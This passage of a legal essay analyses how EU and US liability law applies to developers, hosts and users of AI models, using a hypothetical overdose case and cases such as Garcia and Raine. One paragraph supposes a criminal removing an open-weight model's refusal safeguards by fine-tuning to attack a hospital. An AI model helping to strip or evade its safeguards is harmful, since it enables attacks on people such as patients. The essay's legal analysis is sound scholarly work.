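Recital 18 supports the opposite view, since a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it. An open licence goes a little further because it grants permission, but Firm A knows nothing about the particular change and can't refuse it. Courts should therefore require consent to a specific modification, such as one that Firm A reviewed or distributed as its own, which would also keep the most open licences from carrying the most liability.

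### Defects that appear after release

A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including the lack of an update needed for safety. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through someone else.

Firm A clearly controls the model behind its API. It can also upload a corrected version of its published weights, so a strict reading would give it continuing control over copies it can't find. Under Recital 51, however, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if the owner didn't install the one it supplied. This result is reasonable, since Firm A would be safe from liability for a new vulnerability once it had published a fix, but perhaps not if it had ignored the problem.

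Most mistakes a language model makes are already in the weights at release, however, and an update doesn't cure a defect that existed then. If Firm A's model gave wrong doses for children from the start, Firm A is still liable to an injured patient even if it later published a correction that Clinic C never installed. Under Article 13, someone else's failure doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person; only the injured person's own fault, or that of someone they are responsible for, can. Firm A can try to recover part of the compensation from the clinic afterwards.

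Control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Suppose researchers invent a test in 2028 that exposes a fault in a model Firm A released in 2027, and the model injures someone in 2029. If Firm A's control ended at release, the defence may succeed, because no such test existed then. If Firm A still hosts the model, the defence is weaker, because the firm had a year to run the new test.

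### What an injured person must prove

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the manufacturer presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A warning against medical use on Firm A's download page would help its case, but under recital 31 warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

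This standard is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because people know such models sometimes make mistakes. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor whom MLex interviewed, asks what safety people can expect of a program that learns by itself.

Several rules help the claimant. After someone presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, including summaries that it has to write for the purpose. The court presumes a defect if:

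- the defendant doesn't hand over the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A breach of Article 55 of the AI Act might trigger the second presumption for a model with systemic risk. But Article 55 concerns large-scale harm, so it probably wouldn't help a single patient who received a wrong dose. A breach of medical device rules would help that patient more, if the clinic's system counts as a medical device.

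A court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Under recital 48, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make claims easier to win in those countries.

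Under Recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Unmodified copies of a model's published weights are identical, so a ruling that one copy is defective could help claimants in cases about any other copy.

### A patient harmed in four versions

Suppose Clinic C builds a system that suggests drug doses. In 2027 it suggests ten times the correct dose for a child. A doctor prescribes that dose, and the child is seriously hurt. All the products involved reached the market after December 8, 2026, and the country has passed its new law.

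In every version, the clinic is the manufacturer of the system, because the Directive covers people who develop a product for their own use. Recital 26 extends this to publicly funded services, so a state hospital is in the same position. If the clinic had bought a finished system, the seller would be the manufacturer.

The family can also sue the clinic for medical negligence. IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* points out that such a claim depends on national law and requires proof that someone fell below professional standards. Negligence may be the easier claim here, since a careful doctor might notice a tenfold overdose.

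| What the clinic's system runs on | Who can be liable under the Directive | What the family must show, besides the injury | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's API | Clinic C and Firm A | The system gave the dose, and the service behind it was defective | Firm A and the clinic |
| Host B's service | Clinic C, Host B and Firm A | The same, though only a claim against Firm A depends on a fault in the weights | Host B and the clinic |
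| Firm A's unmodified weights | Clinic C and Firm A | The clinic's copy gave the dose, and for Firm A, the weights were defective at release | The clinic |
| Firm D's fine-tuned version | Clinic C, Firm D and possibly Firm A | Which version gave the dose, and for Firm A, that its original has the same fault | The clinic |

Firm A's API is a digital service that the clinic's system can't work without. The Directive calls this a "related service" and treats it as a component. Firm A may have records of the doctor's question, the answer and the exact version of the model. If an update caused the error, Firm A can't argue that the defect arose after release, because it controlled the update. The family has three years to sue from when they know or should know about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, but a host that deletes prompts after 30 days to protect privacy may have nothing left to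 hand over.

The error in Host B's service could come from Firm A's weights or from something Host B did, such as reducing the model's precision to save memory. The family doesn't need to find out which, because Host B is liable for its whole service. When several companies are liable, each can owe the full amount. If the damage is €1 million, the family can collect all of it from Host B, which can then try to recover a share from Firm A. Under the German bill, the shares depend mainly on who caused most of the harm.

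**Unmodified weights.** Firm A has no logs, so a court can't order it to produce them. The family could request its training and test records. Only the clinic has logs, and it is also a defendant. The court presumes a defect if the law required the system to be able to keep logs and the system couldn't. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

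But the weights remain public, so the family's expert can run the same question through the model a thousand times. If 300 of the answers contain a dangerous dose, that is strong evidence against both Firm A and the clinic.

The expert can run both Firm A's original model and Firm D's fine-tuned version. If only Firm D's version gives dangerous doses, Firm A isn't liable, assuming the licence doesn't treat Firm D's changes as Firm A's. If both versions give dangerous doses, the family can sue all three. If Firm D supplied its version privately and then went out of business, the clinic's copy may be the only one left.

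The family may also have trouble suing a foreign developer. The Directive makes a manufacturer's representative in the EU liable alongside the manufacturer. But a developer with the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't need a representative under that Act, so its victims may have nobody in Europe to sue except the company that ran the model, which makes the clinic's insurance more important.

### What licence disclaimers can do

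Orrick notes that open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties and liability. Under Article 15 of the Directive, such a clause has no effect against an injured person, whether or not that person agreed to it.

Disclaimers can affect claims between companies. Suppose the clinic pays the family and then seeks a share from Firm A. If Firm A was a small business when it released the weights, and the clinic agreed by contract to waive this claim, the clinic can't recover anything. A court would have to decide whether downloading a model under the Apache licence counts as agreeing to a waiver. For a larger developer, the effect of the clause depends on national law.

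Disclaimers therefore tend to shift the cost of harm towards whoever runs the model. A clinic that uses a free download may be the only company that pays. Host B might agree to share the risk in a negotiated contract, which is another benefit of paying for its service.

### Fault-based claims and the withdrawn directive

People can still bring fault-based claims under national law, but they have to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. These claims can cover losses the Directive leaves out, such as a company's losses after a cyberattack, and can be brought against non-commercial publishers. Carelessness is difficult to prove when the evidence is in a developer's training records or on an unknown person's computer.

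In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) went further, calling for liability without fault for general-purpose AI and for including open-source systems, even non-commercial ones. That would have covered weights released by a university, but it would also have exposed volunteers to lawsuits.

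The Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet, is enough.

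Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute links the renewed interest to recent incidents in which companies' experiments harmed others (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The developers still controlled the models involved, so a new law written with those incidents in mind could easily fail to cover published weights, where the evidence is hardest to get.

Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. The new Product Liability Directive is a better basis for compensation, but it doesn't help companies, or people whose losses are purely financial.

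### Lawsuits in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states. An injured person can claim negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or sue over a product's defective design or missing warnings. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product.

The best-known cases concern chatbots that companies host. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app, along with Google, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its answers. She also let the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component proceed. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case didn't produce a final ruling on liability.

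In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer and argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use.

That part of the Raine family's argument depends on hosting, because it concerns what the company could see and didn't act on. The publisher of a downloaded model doesn't see users' messages, so people harmed by the model would have to base their claims on how the publisher designed, tested and released it.

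No court appears to have held a developer liable for an injury that someone caused with a downloaded copy of its weights. Getty sued a publisher of weights in London, but the case concerned copyright, and the claim about the weights failed.

Garcia's claim against Google may be the closest guide to Firm A's liability. Under the usual American rule, a component's maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially took part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved in the app's technology. Firm A has no such involvement with Host B or Clinic C, so they would need to show that the weights were themselves defective. Firm A's position would be weaker if its engineers had helped the clinic install and adjust the model.

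Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Firm A and Firm D can still argue that their own conduct didn't cause the injury. American courts generally don't let a disclaimer defeat a claim for personal injury from a defective new product.

### Foreseeable harm and deliberate misuse

A negligence claim usually covers only harm that a reasonable developer could have foreseen. A developer can easily foresee that someone will ask a general-purpose model about medicine. Liability for deliberate crime is harder to establish, because American courts often treat a criminal's decision as breaking the causal link between the defendant and the injury, unless the defendant should have guarded against that crime.

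Suppose a criminal modifies Firm A's published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Firm A could foresee that someone would modify the model this way, since doing so costs little and is well documented. The patient's family would still have to show that Firm A had a duty to prevent the attack and that the attacker could not have carried it out without this model.

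Under the Directive, by contrast, a criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. But the family must first prove the defect. A model that writes attack code for a criminal who has removed its safeguards may be working as the criminal intended, so the family would have to argue that the public can expect safeguards that are harder to remove. I doubt that a court would accept this for current open-weight models, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning.

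American judges sometimes assess care with a formula from a 1947 case. A precaution is reasonable if:

B < P × L

Skipping a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a test of children's drug doses costs $50,000 and would lower the probability of a $5 million injury by 2 percentage points. P × L is $100,000, so skipping the test is careless. For a cyberattack, P may be close to zero if the attacker could have used an equally capable model that was already public. Under this formula, Firm A's first duty is therefore to test ordinary uses carefully, where nobody else's model would have caused the same injury.

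### Should publishers be liable?

The first argument for shielding publishers from liability is that they can't control how others use their weights. Firm A can't add a warning to the clinic's screen or stop a doctor from trusting a bad answer. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert similarly argues from his own project, Drupal, that someone who uses it to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, and that the project isn't responsible merely because it wrote the code.

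But Drupal does accept responsibility for flaws in the code. When someone reports a vulnerability privately, its security team prepares a fix before telling the public. The same distinction applies to weights. Firm A shouldn't be responsible for the clinic's lack of human checks, but it should be responsible for the wrong doses, because they were in the file it published and only it could have found them before release.

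A better argument for shielding publishers from liability is financial. A host can raise its prices to pay for insurance, and its liability grows with its income. A publisher earns nothing from a download, yet each new user adds to its possible liability for ten years, and the Directive doesn't allow a financial cap. Given that risk, a developer might reasonably decide to offer only an API.

This argument is strong for universities and volunteers, and the Directive already exempts them. It is weaker for companies that publish weights to help sell other products or services, because they can treat compensation as a cost of that business. A developer also isn't liable for every mistake a user makes, because a claimant must show a defect and the developer can defend itself by proving that the fault came from the design of the clinic's system.

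Supporters of liability also argue that it makes developers test their models. A regulator with a few dozen staff can't check whether a model handles children's doses, but a company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to check for itself. The usual reply is that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use. Developers also worry that plaintiffs will use their test results in court as evidence that they knew about a danger. That could discourage testing, unless courts treat a failure to test as at least as damaging as a bad result.

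I would hold commercial publishers liable when a fault already in the weights at release causes harm in a foreseeable use, and hold whoever builds or runs the system liable for other harm. The Directive comes close to this if courts accept that weights are a component and don't treat an open licence as consent to every modification.

This wouldn't compensate everyone. Gomes notes that liability encourages commercial actors to be careful but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. If an anonymous person removes the safeguards from a university's model and uses it to hurt someone, the victim may have nobody to sue. The Directive lets countries pay such victims from compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but only where a defective product caused the damage. A scheme funded by the companies that profit from AI would fit that condition better than making volunteers pay.
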